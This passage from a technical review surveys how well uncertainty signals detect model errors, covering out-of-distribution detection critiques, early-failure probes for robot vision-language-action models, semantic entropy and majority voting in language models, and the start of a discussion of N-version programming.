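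The harm also depends on the kind of change. *CURE-OOD* (2026), a benchmark for models that predict patients' survival, compared several changes in how a hospital acquires its images. Changing the slice thickness had about a thirtieth of the effect of the mildest of three other changes. Many of the usual signals for detecting unfamiliar inputs worked poorly, because they are based on large logits indicating familiarity, whereas in survival prediction a large logit means high risk.

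The score doesn't show which kind of unfamiliarity caused a flag. *Beyond Binary Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) tested several detectors on CIFAR-10 classifiers and found that each separated familiar images from unfamiliar ones well. But the scores for different kinds of unfamiliar image overlapped heavily, and identifying the kind from the scores was much less accurate. So an operator who sees only the score can't tell whether the answer must be wrong or may well be right.

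### Do these detectors measure unfamiliarity?

Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* that a detector built on an ordinary classifier does not properly measure unfamiliarity. A classifier is trained only to tell its own classes apart, so it may learn few features that don't help with this. A classifier trained on cats and dogs might confidently label an aeroplane as a cat if the aeroplane has the feature it uses to tell cats from dogs.

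Signals based on probabilities or logits measure how hard it is to choose among the known labels, while those based on feature vectors measure how far the input lies from the training images in the network's feature space. Neither settles whether the input came from a different source, which is what the user wants to know. For example, a photograph from the same source as the training images may be hard to label because it shows two objects, and an animal from an unseen class may have a feature vector similar to a cat's.

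Li and colleagues demonstrated the second problem by training a network on the aeroplane, cat and truck classes of CIFAR-10. After it reached 95 per cent accuracy, they tested it on dogs. Its training had not required it to tell dogs from cats, so the dogs' feature vectors fell almost entirely among the cats'. The Mahalanobis distance separated the dogs from the familiar images with an AUROC of 0.537, barely better than chance. A smaller network trained on cars and trucks labelled dogs as trucks about as confidently as it labelled real trucks.

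These networks were trained on only two or three classes, which makes such failures likely, so tests on networks trained on all 1,000 ImageNet classes matter more. For each of four such networks, Li and colleagues trained an "oracle", a linear classifier that learns from the feature vectors of both familiar and unfamiliar images, an advantage no real detector has. On difficult collections, even the oracle could not separate the two cleanly. They call the remaining error irreducible for any method that uses these features. That is a little too strong, because the oracle was linear and used only the last layer of features, and a more flexible classifier or an earlier layer might reduce the error.

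Some of the error also came from directions in the feature space unrelated to the difference between familiar and unfamiliar images. The researchers again used knowledge of the unfamiliar images, this time to decide how many main directions to keep, and recomputed the Mahalanobis distance from those alone. Its AUROC rose by more than 10 points on average. But directions that helped one network detect unseen ImageNet-like classes made it worse at detecting textures and photographs of plants and animals. The features often contained the useful information, but finding it required examples of the unfamiliar images.

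Uncertainty signals flagged some familiar images and missed some unfamiliar ones. The networks were much less certain about the many ImageNet photographs that show several objects, although these are as familiar as any other image in the collection. Uncertainty signals separated them from unseen classes with an AUROC of only about 0.6. The networks were also as certain about pictures of striped textures as about familiar images. Across 14 networks and three unfamiliar collections, a confidence threshold that accepted 95 per cent of familiar images also accepted 66.5 per cent of unfamiliar ones.

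Li and colleagues found a similar pattern in text, using a language model trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. About 96 per cent of sentence pairs from a collection based on image captions passed a confidence threshold set in the same way. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because the caption pairs pose the same task with the same three possible answers. The model may have judged many of them correctly, and accepting those would not have been a mistake.

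### Can better training or more data fix the problem?

Li and colleagues also tested the usual remedies. Combining a feature signal with a confidence signal helped on some networks and collections but not consistently. Outlier Exposure, which trains a network to be unsure about strange images, improved the detection of most unseen classes but reduced accuracy by more than 10 per cent on familiar classes with a changed appearance. That makes it a poor choice for a hospital that wants correct readings from a new scanner.

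Adding a "none of these" class has a similar limit. One network was trained to recognise keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as examples of "none of these". It put bottles and cans in that class but did badly on hamsters and mice, which are more like porcupines than like cups.

One argument against using epistemic uncertainty to detect unfamiliar inputs is that, with enough training data, the models that fit become more and more alike. The disagreement between them then shrinks towards zero, although unfamiliar inputs still exist. In one experiment, a network's final layer learned to recognise aeroplanes, dogs and trucks from increasing amounts of data, and its estimate of epistemic uncertainty became less useful for detection. The argument works best for a small final layer like this one. Large networks can agree on every familiar image and still disagree on unfamiliar ones,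 so more data need not remove all of that disagreement.

Generative models have this problem too. The previous section showed that a perfect model of the training data can give unfamiliar images a higher likelihood, and Li and colleagues give an example in which improving the model makes detection worse. Familiar inputs are numbers from a bell curve centred on 0, and unfamiliar ones come from a curve centred on 2, both with a standard deviation of 1. A model with the correct centre of 0 assigns lower likelihood to numbers farther from 0 in either direction, and its AUROC is 0.86. A model with its centre wrongly placed far below 0 describes the training data badly, but it assigns lower likelihood to larger numbers, which is the best possible ordering here, and its AUROC is 0.92.

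A model can also be accurate about details that don't matter to its users. Suppose the training images show equal numbers of dogs and cats, but 1,000 breeds of dog and only 10 of cat. A model that has learned how common each breed is will treat every dog as 100 times less likely than every cat, which doesn't help someone who wants to detect birds.

Larger models and more varied training data helped. With a threshold that accepted 95 per cent of familiar images, the energy signal accepted 78 per cent of images from unseen ImageNet-like classes on a standard network, and 47 per cent on a very large one pretrained on images from across the internet. Even on the larger network, the oracle's error was above 5 per cent. Some of the best results for other networks deserve less weight, because their pretraining data included the larger image collection from which the "unseen" classes came.

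### Scoring a monitor by the errors it catches

If the aim is to avoid wrong answers, one can score a monitor by the wrong answers it catches. Guérin and colleagues tested how well detecting unfamiliar inputs substitutes for detecting wrong answers. They paired each of three sets of familiar images with nine kinds of unfamiliar image (three with classes not seen in training, three with altered appearance, and three with tiny malicious changes designed to fool the network). They ran two networks on each pairing. Since they knew which images were unfamiliar, they could simulate a perfect OOD detector and count the errors it caught.

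On unseen classes, every flag marked an error, because the model could not name the right class. But the median recall was below 0.93, so in most of these tests the perfect detector missed more than 7 per cent of the errors. The missed errors were all on familiar images. Recall was even lower for altered and malicious images, and many of the flagged answers were correct.

The recall figure also depends on how common the unfamiliar inputs are. Suppose a classifier gets 70 of 1,000 familiar images wrong and also receives 1,000 images from unseen classes. A perfect detector of unseen classes catches 1,000 of the 1,070 errors, or 93 per cent. If only 50 images come from unseen classes, it catches 50 of 120, or 42 per cent. A benchmark with many unfamiliar images therefore greatly overstates the share of errors that detection would catch where such images are rare.

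Guérin and colleagues compared six real monitors and found that ranking them by the errors they caught gave different results from ranking them by OOD detection. They also found a simple way to improve one monitor, which draws a box around the feature vectors of the training images and flags whatever falls outside. Their network got a few training images wrong (127 of 50,000 in one case), whose feature vectors tend to lie far from the rest and stretch the box. Leaving such images out raised average recall from 0.75 to 0.77, while precision stayed at about 0.68.

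Jaeger and colleagues argue that researchers should judge the monitor and the classifier together, because an AUROC for finding errors can improve when the classifier starts making mistakes that are easier to detect. They recommend the *area under the risk–coverage curve* (AURC), which averages the error rate among accepted answers over every possible threshold. In the five-answer example from the first section, the signals were 0.9 and 0.4 for wrong answers and 0.5, 0.3 and 0.1 for right ones. Accepting the answers one at a time, from the lowest signal to the highest, gives error rates of 0, 0, 1/3, 1/4 and 2/5, which average 0.20. Even a perfect signal would give 0.13, because two of the five answers are wrong. A lower AURC is better, and it falls when the classifier makes fewer mistakes or the signal ranks them better.

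They compared signals from several research fields on six image collections, with shifts ranging from blurred pictures to new classes. Plain confidence, sometimes averaged over repeated runs with parts of the network randomly switched off, was best or close to best on ordinary test images and on nearly every shift except new classes. The table gives their results for one vision transformer with CIFAR-100 as the familiar data.

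| Test images | Error rate among accepted answers, confidence | Error rate among accepted answers, Mahalanobis distance |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 1.4% | 2.1% |
| Unseen kinds of object within known categories | 7.0% | 15.8% |
| Known classes, corrupted images | 6.9% | 8.3% |
| New classes, CIFAR-10 | 23.8% | 21.9% |
| New classes, varied small photographs | 25.5% | 22.2% |
| New classes, house numbers | 45.6% | 47.0% |

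The distance works better than confidence only on some of the new classes. In the second row, where the classifier could still be right, using the distance instead of confidence more than doubled the error rate.

Jaeger and colleagues also found that some earlier comparisons had underrated confidence as a signal because of rounding. In the standard 32-bit number format, a very high confidence can round to exactly 1. For one vision transformer on CIFAR-10, this happened to 82 per cent of the images, so confidence could not rank them. Switching to 64 bits raised the AUROC of confidence for finding errors from 0.86 to 0.95.

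The two-score classifier from the first section is meant to combine the benefits of both approaches. To evaluate it, Li, Sha and colleagues (a different group from the critics of OOD detection) proposed a joint measure called *DS-AURC*. It counts an accepted image as an error if it is misclassified or comes from an unfamiliar source. Many pairs of thresholds accept the same share of familiar images, so for each share the measure takes the pair with the lowest error rate, then averages those rates.

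On ImageNet, adding the Mahalanobis distance to confidence reduced this average from 9.8 to 7.7 per cent for far-OOD images but only from 24.1 to 22.6 per cent for near-OOD ones, which are harder to detect. On CIFAR-100, the best second score reduced it from 36.8 to 31.3 per cent for far-OOD images but only from 20.2 to 19.6 per cent for near-OOD ones.

These figures are also optimistic, because DS-AURC is calculated with the best pair of thresholds chosen in hindsight. A second score can never make it worse, since that score's threshold can be set so low that it rejects nothing. A fairer test is to fix the thresholds on one collection of images and use them on another. The group did this with a second measure, *F1*, which balances the share of accepted answers that are right against the share of all familiar images that the system accepts and labels correctly. They chose thresholds using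 CIFAR-10 as the unfamiliar images and then tested on handwritten digits. Two scores together reached an F1 of 26.0 out of 100, against 24.4 for confidence alone and 24.9 for the OOD score alone. With the best thresholds for the digits, they would have reached 31.9. Using both scores still helped, but most of the possible gain depended on knowing what the unfamiliar images would be.

### What the defenders of OOD detection can answer

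Scoring by errors requires knowing which answers are wrong. A hospital with a new scanner may not know this for months, and by then the errors may already have caused harm. A detector of unfamiliar inputs needs only the inputs themselves. It can show that conditions have changed since the last test and that the measured error rate may no longer apply. That can justify a new check even if most of the answers turn out to be right.

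Defenders can also point out that a classifier is always wrong on inputs from classes it wasn't trained on, so correctly flagging such an input always identifies an error. When the classifier is confident, the flag is often the only sign of that error. Li and colleagues' strongest results concern the last layer of an ordinary classifier, while GRAM, which did well in the previous section's comparison, uses many layers.

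The best evidence that feature vectors can also help detect errors comes from *A Canary in the Neural Mine* (Shin and Kim, 2026). Shin and Kim argue that signals designed for OOD detection usually do worse than confidence at finding a classifier's mistakes because most distances in feature space largely measure how well the classes separate, which confidence already reflects. In one test, comparing an input with its predicted class instead of the whole training set improved a distance signal's AUROC by 5.6 points, but by only about 0.2 once they combined the signal with confidence.

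CANARY therefore removes the 512 directions in which the training features vary most. It then measures how far the remainder lies from correctly classified training images of the predicted class, and combines that distance with the network's confidence. All its settings were chosen without any unfamiliar images. In 385 tests with shifted images, on five networks, it matched or beat confidence alone in 382, and the differences in the other three were within the noise. The gains were small for networks whose confidence was already a good guide, and largest on natural changes, such as drawings and unusual photographs of familiar objects. So the features seem useful for checking whether an image is unusual *for the label it received*, and even then they mostly supplement confidence.

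### Early warning in robots

A robot's mistakes develop over time, so a signal may help even if it rises only shortly before the failure. Researchers have begun to look for such signals in *vision-language-action models*, which turn camera images and a written instruction directly into movements. A change in lighting or an obstructed camera can make these models fail after starting a task reasonably well.

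Mahato and Ren (2026), in *Early Warning Signals for OpenVLA Failure under Visual Distribution Shift*, tested OpenVLA, an open model with seven billion parameters, on five simulated tasks. They ran 100 attempts with normal images and 100 with a black rectangle over part of each image. The rectangle cut the success rate from 57 to 17 per cent. They recorded the model's internal activations at every step and trained a small classifier, called a *probe*, to recognise from those activations the steps just before a failure.

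In failed attempts with the rectangle, the best probe separated the last 15 steps before the failure from earlier ones with an AUROC of 0.972. A simpler signal, based on the average difference between failed and successful attempts, reached 0.654. The third signal, a form of contradiction, was how much the model's chosen movements varied when Mahato and Ren shifted the image slightly several times. Its AUROC was 0.496, about chance, so the movements were no less consistent when the robot was about to fail.

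The probe's score is less impressive than it seems. The probe was trained and tested on attempts with the same tasks, starting positions and random seed, so it may have detected the situation rather than the approaching failure. Steps just before a failure are also rare, and the probe's precision, averaged over all levels of recall, was only 0.35. When Mahato and Ren applied it without retraining to attempts with a jittering camera, the AUROC fell to 0.689. They also tried a colour change, under which no attempt failed, so any alarm from a detector of unfamiliarity would have been false. However, this result is hard to reconcile with the 43 failures on unaltered images.

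The same probe still gave 3.3 warnings per attempt on normal runs, even though its threshold was set on those runs. Some warnings may have been justified, since the robot often fails on normal images too, but an operator would soon tire of them.

The timing of the warnings is less certain. Mahato and Ren chose the 15 steps as the period to label, and they measured lead times only in runs where a warning changed what the robot did. When each warning made the robot pause for a few steps, there were ten warnings per attempt, and they preceded failure by 182 steps. The probe had learned to recognise the last 20 steps, so the 182-step lead looks more like the result of frequent false alarms than early detection. The failure times were also rough, because simple rules assigned them automatically and nobody checked them. If no rule detected a failure, the software recorded the time limit as the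 failure time, which could be long after the robot had lost any chance of success.

To address the timing problem, Podolinsky, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Failure Prediction and Classification in Vision-Language-Action Models Via Calibrated Latent Probing*, collected 3,180 robot attempts and marked the moment in each failure when the robot made an obvious mistake or got so stuck that someone needed to step in. They suspected that training on steps after that moment teaches a probe to recognise a failure that has already happened, which doesn't help prevent it, so they trained theirs only on the steps before. On unseen tasks, this improved a measure of early detection by up to 30 per cent over the best earlier probe. False alarms on new tasks remained hard to control. They stayed within the set limit in 40 to 86 per cent of runs, depending on the setting, compared with at most 21 per cent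 for other methods.

Other papers score such monitors differently. *VLA-FAIL* (2026) combines a Mahalanobis distance with a check on whether successive movements agree, and introduces a measure of both whether a failure is detected and how early. *RESCUE* (2026) evaluates monitors together with the interventions they trigger, and concludes that the quality of a monitor's failure predictions is not enough to judge it.

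## What does it show when a model answers the same question differently each time?

Mahato and Ren shifted a robot's camera image to see whether its movements would change. Consistency is simpler to test in a language model, because it can answer the same question many times with no change to the input. The model writes one token at a time, and the software usually draws each token at random, using the probabilities from the softmax function. Two runs can therefore start with different words and end with different answers. Drawing several answers to the same question is called *resampling*.

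A setting called the *temperature* controls how much the runs vary. The software divides every logit by the temperature before applying softmax. For the logits 2, 1 and 0.1 from the first section, halving the temperature from 1 to 0.5 raises the top probability from 0.66 to 0.86. At temperatures near zero, the model picks the most likely token every time and produces its *greedy* answer. Any measure of this variation depends on the temperature, so a threshold chosen at one temperature may not suit another.

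### Counting meanings instead of wordings

Answers can differ in wording but agree in meaning. "Paris" and "The capital of France is Paris" are different strings, and an entropy computed over strings would count the difference as uncertainty. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, set out the method that most later work uses:

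1. Sample several answers to the question. They used ten.
2. Take the answers in turn and compare each with one member of every existing group. If the two sentences imply each other, put the new answer in that group. If it fits no group, start a new one.
3. Estimate the probability p(c) of each group c.
4. Compute the entropy of the groups:

SE = −Σ_c p(c) log p(c)

For the third step, one can add up the model's probabilities for the answers in each group, adjusted for length and rescaled to sum to one. A simpler method is to count the share of samples in each group. Counting worked about as well and needs only the answers, so outsiders can use it on commercial models whose probabilities are hidden.

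A second language model judges whether one answer implies another. It has to see the question too, because "Paris" implies nothing by itself. The method groups two answers together only if each implies the other, which can separate answers that a person would count as the same. One model, asked when a broadcaster's digital service was launched, sometimes answered 1 October 1998 and sometimes just 1998. The year doesn't imply the full date, so the method formed two groups and wrongly flagged the answer.

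In *Can Small Language Models Know What They Don't Know?* (Mudgal, 2026), a model with half a billion parameters answered a four-option question five times, giving D, A, B, D and C. D therefore has probability 0.4, and A, B and C have 0.2 each. Using base-2 logarithms to measure entropy in bits, D contributes 0.4 × 1.32 = 0.53 and each of the others contributes 0.2 × 2.32 = 0.46, for a total of 1.92 bits. Five identical answers would score 0 and five different ones 2.32, so 1.92 is close to the maximum. The right answer was B, which appeared only once. Because 1.92 exceeded the threshold of 1.34, Mudgal's system flagged the question and passed it to a larger model, which answered B.

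The maximum entropy is log k, where k is the number of samples. *Evaluating Escalation Signals for LLM Routing* (2026) therefore divides the entropy by log k, which puts the result between 0 and 1 for any number of samples. In Mudgal's example, the normalized entropy is 0.83.

Looking at a single answer token by token would have missed the problem. Mudgal recorded a token entropy of 0.000 bits for the answer D, as if the model were certain, yet it wrote A, B and C on other runs. This can happen when a model writes out some working first. Bahuguna (2026), in *When Self-Consistency Backfires*, measured it in a seven-billion-parameter model on 198 graduate-level science questions from GPQA Diamond. Even when a sample disagreed with the model's most common answer, its letter was typically about 700 million times as probable as the next-best letter. The randomness had entered earlier, while the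 model was writing the working that settled the answer. Mudgal's small models usually answered without any working, so this explains his example less well, and the 0.000 may partly reflect how he measured it.

### What scattered answers reveal

Farquhar and colleagues wanted to detect *confabulations*, their term for answers that are both wrong and arbitrary, meaning that they change with the random seed. In their example, a model answering the same question about the target of the cancer drug sotorasib sometimes named the correct mutation, KRAS G12C, and sometimes a different one, KRAS G12D.

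Tests of semantic entropy covered 30 combinations of model and task, including trivia, biomedical questions and simple arithmetic. It predicted wrong answers with an average AUROC of 0.79, against 0.69 for entropy over exact wordings. A classifier trained on the model's internal activations also scored 0.69, and did worse when its training questions came from a different dataset. Semantic entropy needs no labelled examples, so a change of subject affects it less. Its AUROC stayed between 0.78 and 0.81 across three model families and sizes from 7 to 70 billion parameters. The tests counted every wrong answer as a failure, including those the model gave consistently, so 0.79 probably understates how well the method finds arbitrary wrong answers.

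Longer texts need an extra step, because two biographies of the same person can differ just by covering different facts. Farquhar and colleagues had GPT-4 write biographies of 21 people and split them into 150 factual claims. For each claim, a language model wrote questions that the claim would answer, and GPT-4 answered each question three more times. They computed the entropy of each question's answers together with the original claim, then averaged it over the questions. This worked better than asking GPT-4 directly whether the claim was likely to be true.

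A model's answers also vary when the question is ambiguous. If a user asks how old Cambridge is, one run may give the age of the city in England and another the age of the city in Massachusetts, and both may be right. Farquhar and colleagues do not try to separate this uncertainty about what the question means (aleatoric) from uncertainty due to the model's lack of knowledge (epistemic), so high semantic entropy can mean either one.

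### Why a settled mistake produces no signal

Semantic entropy is calculated without reference to the right answer. Suppose a model gives the right answer to one question with probability 0.95, and a wrong answer to another question with the same probability. In both cases, ten samples will all agree about 60 per cent of the time. Drawing a thousand samples would give a better estimate of the model's probabilities, but would not show which of the two answers is true. Sampling therefore shows whether the model has a settled answer, but not whether that answer is right. *Epistemic Observability in Language Models* (2026) points out that when a model is trained to admit ignorance, its routine "I don't know" also has low entropy, like a confidently stated fact.

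Models can be consistently wrong about common misconceptions, which appear repeatedly in their training data. *The Confidence Manifold* (2026) tested semantic entropy on TruthfulQA, a collection of questions that people often get wrong. Wrong answers had an average entropy of 0.115 and right ones 0.060, a difference that was real but small compared with the variation within each group. Semantic entropy separated wrong answers from right ones with an AUROC of only 0.58, while probes trained on the model's activations reached 0.77 to 0.92.

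Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) isolated these mistakes in *Too Consistent to Detect*. For each wrong greedy answer, they drew 15 more samples at a temperature of 0.5. If all 15 meant the same as the greedy answer, they called it a *self-consistent error*, and otherwise an *inconsistent error*. They then tested how well several signals separated each kind from right answers. For an eight-billion-parameter Llama model on science questions, semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.88 on inconsistent errors and 0.46 on self-consistent ones. Across four models and two sets of questions, its scores ranged from 0.82 to 0.92 on inconsistent errors and from 0.36 to 0.54 on self-consistent ones.

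A score below chance is expected here. If every self-consistent error has an entropy of exactly zero, it can at best tie with a right answer, and a tie counts as half. If 8 per cent of the right answers vary a little, the errors score below those answers and the AUROC is 0.92 × 0.5 = 0.46. The result follows partly from the definition, since Tan and colleagues selected the errors for their consistency and then tested a detector that measures inconsistency.

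Their results for other signals are more informative because the definition doesn't force those signals to fail. The average probability of the answer's tokens might, as *Evaluating Escalation Signals for LLM Routing* suggests, catch a mistake that the model repeats but assigns a low probability, but it scored only 0.46 to 0.63 on self-consistent errors. Probes scored 0.75 to 0.86 when trained and tested on the same kind of question, though they too did better on inconsistent errors (0.86 to 0.96). Adding the activations of a second model that reads the answer improved the results further. The next section covers comparisons between models.

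Tan and colleagues counted inconsistent and self-consistent errors in nine models with one to 72 billion parameters. The larger models made far fewer inconsistent errors, but about as many self-consistent errors or slightly more. As models improve, resampling may therefore miss a growing share of their remaining errors. All nine were openly available models from 2024, and the trend may not have continued in the far more capable leading models of late 2026.

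Ding (2026), in *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, analysed 265,000 answers collected by 53 members of a graduate computing course, with 50 samples for each question. On GPQA Diamond, GPT-4.1 gave the same answer in at least 80 per cent of its samples for 77 per cent of the results, and 48 per cent of those high-agreement answers were wrong. A smaller version of the model gave consistent answers less often but was no less accurate. Agreement still correlated with correctness in all twelve of Ding's comparisons, but only modestly (0.20 to 0.59).

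The students wrote their own prompts and did not record the exact version of each model, which makes the 48 per cent less certain. Ding reran part of the comparison on 48 questions with a fixed prompt and a known version, and again found that the larger model gave more consistent answers but was no more accurate. GPT-4.1 dates from April 2025 and answered without a separate reasoning stage. Some of the agreement may also have come from a preference for certain answer positions, because shuffling the options lowered accuracy. The correlations were higher on competition mathematics, where the answer can be any whole number from 0 to 999, so samples can differ more.

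Training a model to be an assistant can further reduce the spread of its answers. In one test, the AUROC of semantic entropy fell from 0.78 on untuned models to 0.51 on tuned ones (*The Alignment Paradox*, 2026).

### What happens when the samples vote

The usual way to use several samples is to return the most common answer, which is called *self-consistency* or majority voting. This helps when the model gives the right answer most often and hurts when it gives a wrong answer most often. If a model gives the right answer 40 per cent of the time and one particular wrong answer 60 per cent of the time, a single sample is right 40 per cent of the time, a majority vote of three samples 35 per cent, and a vote of nine 27 per cent.

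Bahuguna found that voting with 64 samples instead of one lowered the chance of a right answer on 57 per cent of the GPQA Diamond questions for one small model and on 66 per cent for another. Overall accuracy still rose slightly, from 34 to 37 per cent for the first model and from 27 to 31 per cent for the second, because large gains on a few questions outweighed small losses on many. These models got most of the questions wrong, so their most frequent answer was often wrong, and the result is weak evidence about tasks that a model does well.

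Bahuguna hoped that agreement would show which questions to put to a vote, but it did not. Even in the group of questions with the most agreement, the most common answer was right only 52.5 per cent of the time for the first model and 28.6 per cent for the second. He had no explanation and left it as an open problem.

### Reasoning makes errors fewer and more alike

Many recent models write out a long chain of reasoning before they answer. This might spread their errors out, since a long argument can go wrong in many ways. Comparing a reasoning model with an ordinary one can't isolate the effect of reasoning, because the two usually differ in training data and size as well. *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* (Althoubi, 2026) instead uses Qwen3, which lets users switch reasoning on and off in the same model. It compares the two modes in versions with 8 and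 32 billion parameters, and adds four other models to check that the results are not peculiar to Qwen3. Counting the two modes separately, this makes eight models, each of which answered 1,171 problems eight times, for 74,944 samples in all. The problems came from five benchmarks, of which three were mathematics tests with open answers and two were multiple-choice tests.

Voting works best when wrong answers differ from each other, because they then split their votes. Althoubi measured how far they coincide with a *collision index*, the chance that two wrong answers drawn at random from the samples for a problem are the same:

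C = Σ_a n_a (n_a − 1) / [n (n − 1)]

Here n is the number of samples that get the problem wrong, and n_a is the number of those that give the answer a. Suppose six of the eight samples are wrong, and of those six, four give 12, one gives 15 and one gives 20. The index is (4 × 3 + 1 × 0 + 1 × 0) / (6 × 5) = 12/30 = 0.4. It would be 0 if all six answers were different and 1 if all six were the same. He averaged the index over the problems with at least two wrong samples.

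| Benchmark | 8B, reasoning off | 8B, reasoning on | 32B, reasoning off | 32B, reasoning on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 (open answers) | 0.38 | 0.51 | 0.30 | 0.49 |
| AIME (open answers) | 0.14 | 0.26 | 0.10 | 0.19 |
| AMC (open answers) | 0.22 | 0.25 | 0.16 | 0.59 |
| GPQA Diamond (four options) | 0.65 | 0.77 | 0.61 | 0.74 |
| MMLU-Pro (ten options) | 0.60 | 0.75 | 0.59 | 0.77 |

The index rose in all ten comparisons. If reasoning had no effect and the comparisons were independent, the chance of this would be about one in a thousand. They are not fully independent, though, and several of the differences are small enough to be chance, so the consistent direction is better evidence than any single comparison.

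The two modes also get different problems wrong. The 8B model had at least two wrong answers on 25 of the 500 MATH problems with reasoning on, compared with 117 with it off, and those 25 may simply be the ones with a tempting wrong answer. Althoubi therefore repeated the comparison using only problems on which both modes made at least two errors. The index rose in nine of the ten comparisons, and the tenth had too few such problems.

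On the mathematics tests, reasoning also reduced the number of distinct answers, for example from 522 to 339 on MATH-500 for the 8B model. On multiple-choice questions, the model used every option in both modes, but with reasoning more of the errors fell on the same option. Althoubi argues that a bias toward certain answer positions can't be the cause, because the model and the question were the same in both modes, but such a bias could be stronger in one mode than in the other.

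Reasoning also reduces the model's errors, which largely hides this effect. Voting can fail on problems where fewer than half the samples are right. Averaged over the ten comparisons, the share of such problems fell from 37 per cent with reasoning off to 14 per cent with it on. On MATH-500, voting raised the 8B model's accuracy from 84.4 to 89.4 per cent with reasoning off, and from 94.8 to 96.4 per cent with it on. In both cases it removed a little under a third of the errors, although the gain in accuracy was much smaller with reasoning on.

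On problems where only a minority of samples were right, voting still produced the right answer 14.4 per cent of the time for models without reasoning and 9.8 per cent for models with it. That fits the idea that voting works less well when errors are concentrated, but there were too few such problems to rule out chance.

Althoubi suggests that concentration is the missing explanation for Bahuguna's result. It can be only part of the explanation, because neither of Bahuguna's models, nor GPT-4.1 in Ding's study, used a reasoning mode, so errors can evidently concentrate on one answer without one.

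### Can confidence rescue the vote?

If some samples deserve more trust than others, the system could give them more weight in the vote. Althoubi tested seven ways of weighting votes by confidence on eight models and five benchmarks, a total of 280 combinations. None beat plain majority voting after he corrected for the number of tests. Without the correction, only five reached the usual standard of significance, and chance alone would produce up to 14. Weighting changed the chosen answer in only 1.5 per cent of cases, and the weighted vote was right in 56.3 per cent of those.

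Resampling can still help find the questions a model is likely to get wrong. In the same study, the entropy of the eight answers separated right from wrong with an average AUROC of 0.83 to 0.88, depending on the model. But a weighted vote requires knowing which sample to trust within a single question. Bahuguna's figures show the same difference. Over the whole benchmark, right samples were about six percentage points more likely than wrong ones to give their letter by a very large margin. Among samples for the same question, that advantage disappeared.

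Reasoning also made agreement slightly less useful for ranking questions. On the four benchmarks other than MATH-500, turning reasoning on lowered agreement's AUROC from 0.87 to 0.81 for the 8B model and from 0.89 to 0.83 for the 32B model, though the difference did not appear on every individual benchmark. In a predictor that combined six signals, a higher log-probability for the final answer counted as evidence of correctness for the 8B model with reasoning off, but as evidence of error with reasoning on. This reversal did not occur in the 32B model.

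A low AUROC on a multiple-choice test need not mean that the signal is poor, because some right answers are lucky guesses. Suppose a model knows a share K of the answers and guesses the rest, with a chance c of being right each time. Its accuracy is then a = K + (1 − K)c. One model in the study had an accuracy of 0.386 on four-option questions, so K is 0.18, and 53 per cent of its right answers were lucky guesses. A signal based on the model's own output can separate lucky guesses from unlucky ones only by chance, so its AUROC can be at most 0.47 + 0.53/2 = 0.735. The agreement signal reached 0.605, which is less poor compared with that limit than with a perfect score of 1.

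### Combining spread with a probe

A probe can use information that the spread of sampled answers does not contain, so it may catch some of the mistakes a model makes consistently. In *Entropy Alone is Insufficient for Safe Selective Prediction in LLMs*, Phillips, Gustafsson and colleagues (2026) tested a combination of the two for *selective prediction*, in which a system answers only when its estimated risk is below a threshold. They computed semantic entropy from ten samples and trained a probe on the model's activations, read just before it began to answer, to predict whether the answer would be right. They then combined the entropy and the probe's prediction into one risk score, using a simple formula with two fitted weights.

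The tests covered four models with three to eight billion parameters, using trivia, biomedical questions and a harder set of open-ended medical questions. Many of the trivia answers from one model, Qwen3-4B, had a semantic entropy at or near zero, and these included both right and wrong answers. The probe often gave the wrong answers a higher risk score than right answers with the same entropy. On the trivia questions, semantic entropy alone had an AUROC of 0.84, the probe alone 0.89 and the combination 0.91.

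The combined scores also worked better under strict limits on error. Phillips and colleagues set a target error rate, chose the loosest threshold that met it on one set of questions, and checked the actual error rate on another. With the entropy-based scores, Ministral-8B could not get below 15 per cent error on the biomedical questions without refusing nearly all of them. The mistakes it made consistently had the lowest risk scores, so tightening the threshold did not remove them. The combined scores came much closer to the targets. Semantic entropy still had the higher AUROC on these questions, 0.81 against 0.79, which supports their warning that a good AUROC does not guarantee good performance at a strict threshold.

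However, semantic entropy alone had a higher AUROC than the combination in seven of the twelve pairings of model and question set, including every test of Llama and Ministral. Much of the improvement that Phillips and colleagues report is over signals that take less computation, such as the average probability of the tokens in a single answer.

The clearest failure was on the hard medical questions, which the models answered correctly only 17 to 23 per cent of the time. For Ministral, adding the probe lowered the AUROC from 0.77 to 0.63, and the average gap between the target and actual error rates grew from 20 to 53 percentage points. The probe alone scored only 0.57, and the combined score gave it too much weight. Phillips and colleagues suggest that a probe is harder to calibrate when the model is seldom right. They fitted the combining weights on the same questions that had trained the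 probe, which can make a probe look more reliable than it is. Each test used only about 150 questions, so the smaller differences between methods may not be real.

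## What can be learned when different models, or a model's related answers, contradict each other?

Resampling a model can't expose a mistake that the model makes every time. A different model may not make the same mistake, and then the two answers will contradict each other.

When a question has exactly one right answer and two systems answer it differently, at least one of them is wrong. If e_A and e_B are the systems' error rates and d is the share of questions on which they disagree, then

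e_A + e_B ≥ d

If two systems answer the same 100 questions and disagree on 30, they have made at least 30 errors between them, so at least one has an error rate of 15 per cent or more. The same counting works for larger groups. If five systems give the answers X, X, X, Y and Z, at least two are wrong, because no more than three agree.

The bound sets no upper limit on the errors. The two systems could both be right or both be wrong on all 70 questions where they agree, so either system's error rate could still be anything from zero to 100 per cent.

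Agreement is evidence of correctness only if the systems tend to make different mistakes. Suppose two systems each get 80 per cent of four-option questions right, their errors are independent, and each picks at random among the wrong options. Both are right on 64 per cent of questions and both choose the same wrong option on 1.3 per cent, so 98 per cent of the answers they share are right. If they always make the same mistakes, they agree on everything and only 80 per cent of the shared answers are right.

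### Do separately written programs fail separately?

Engineers were comparing the outputs of different programs long before language models existed. In *N-version programming*, separate teams write several programs from one specification, and the system runs them all and takes the majority output. Some also proposed testing software by running two versions on many inputs and treating every matching output as correct. Both methods rely on separately written programs rarely failing in the same way.

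Knight and Leveson, in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), tested whether separately written programs fail independently. Twenty-seven students at two universities each wrote a program that read simulated radar data and decided whether to launch an interceptor missile. The students were told not to discuss the work, and each program had to pass 200 random tests. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 programs on the same million random inputs and counted a failure whenever any of a program's 241 results differed from a trusted reference program's.

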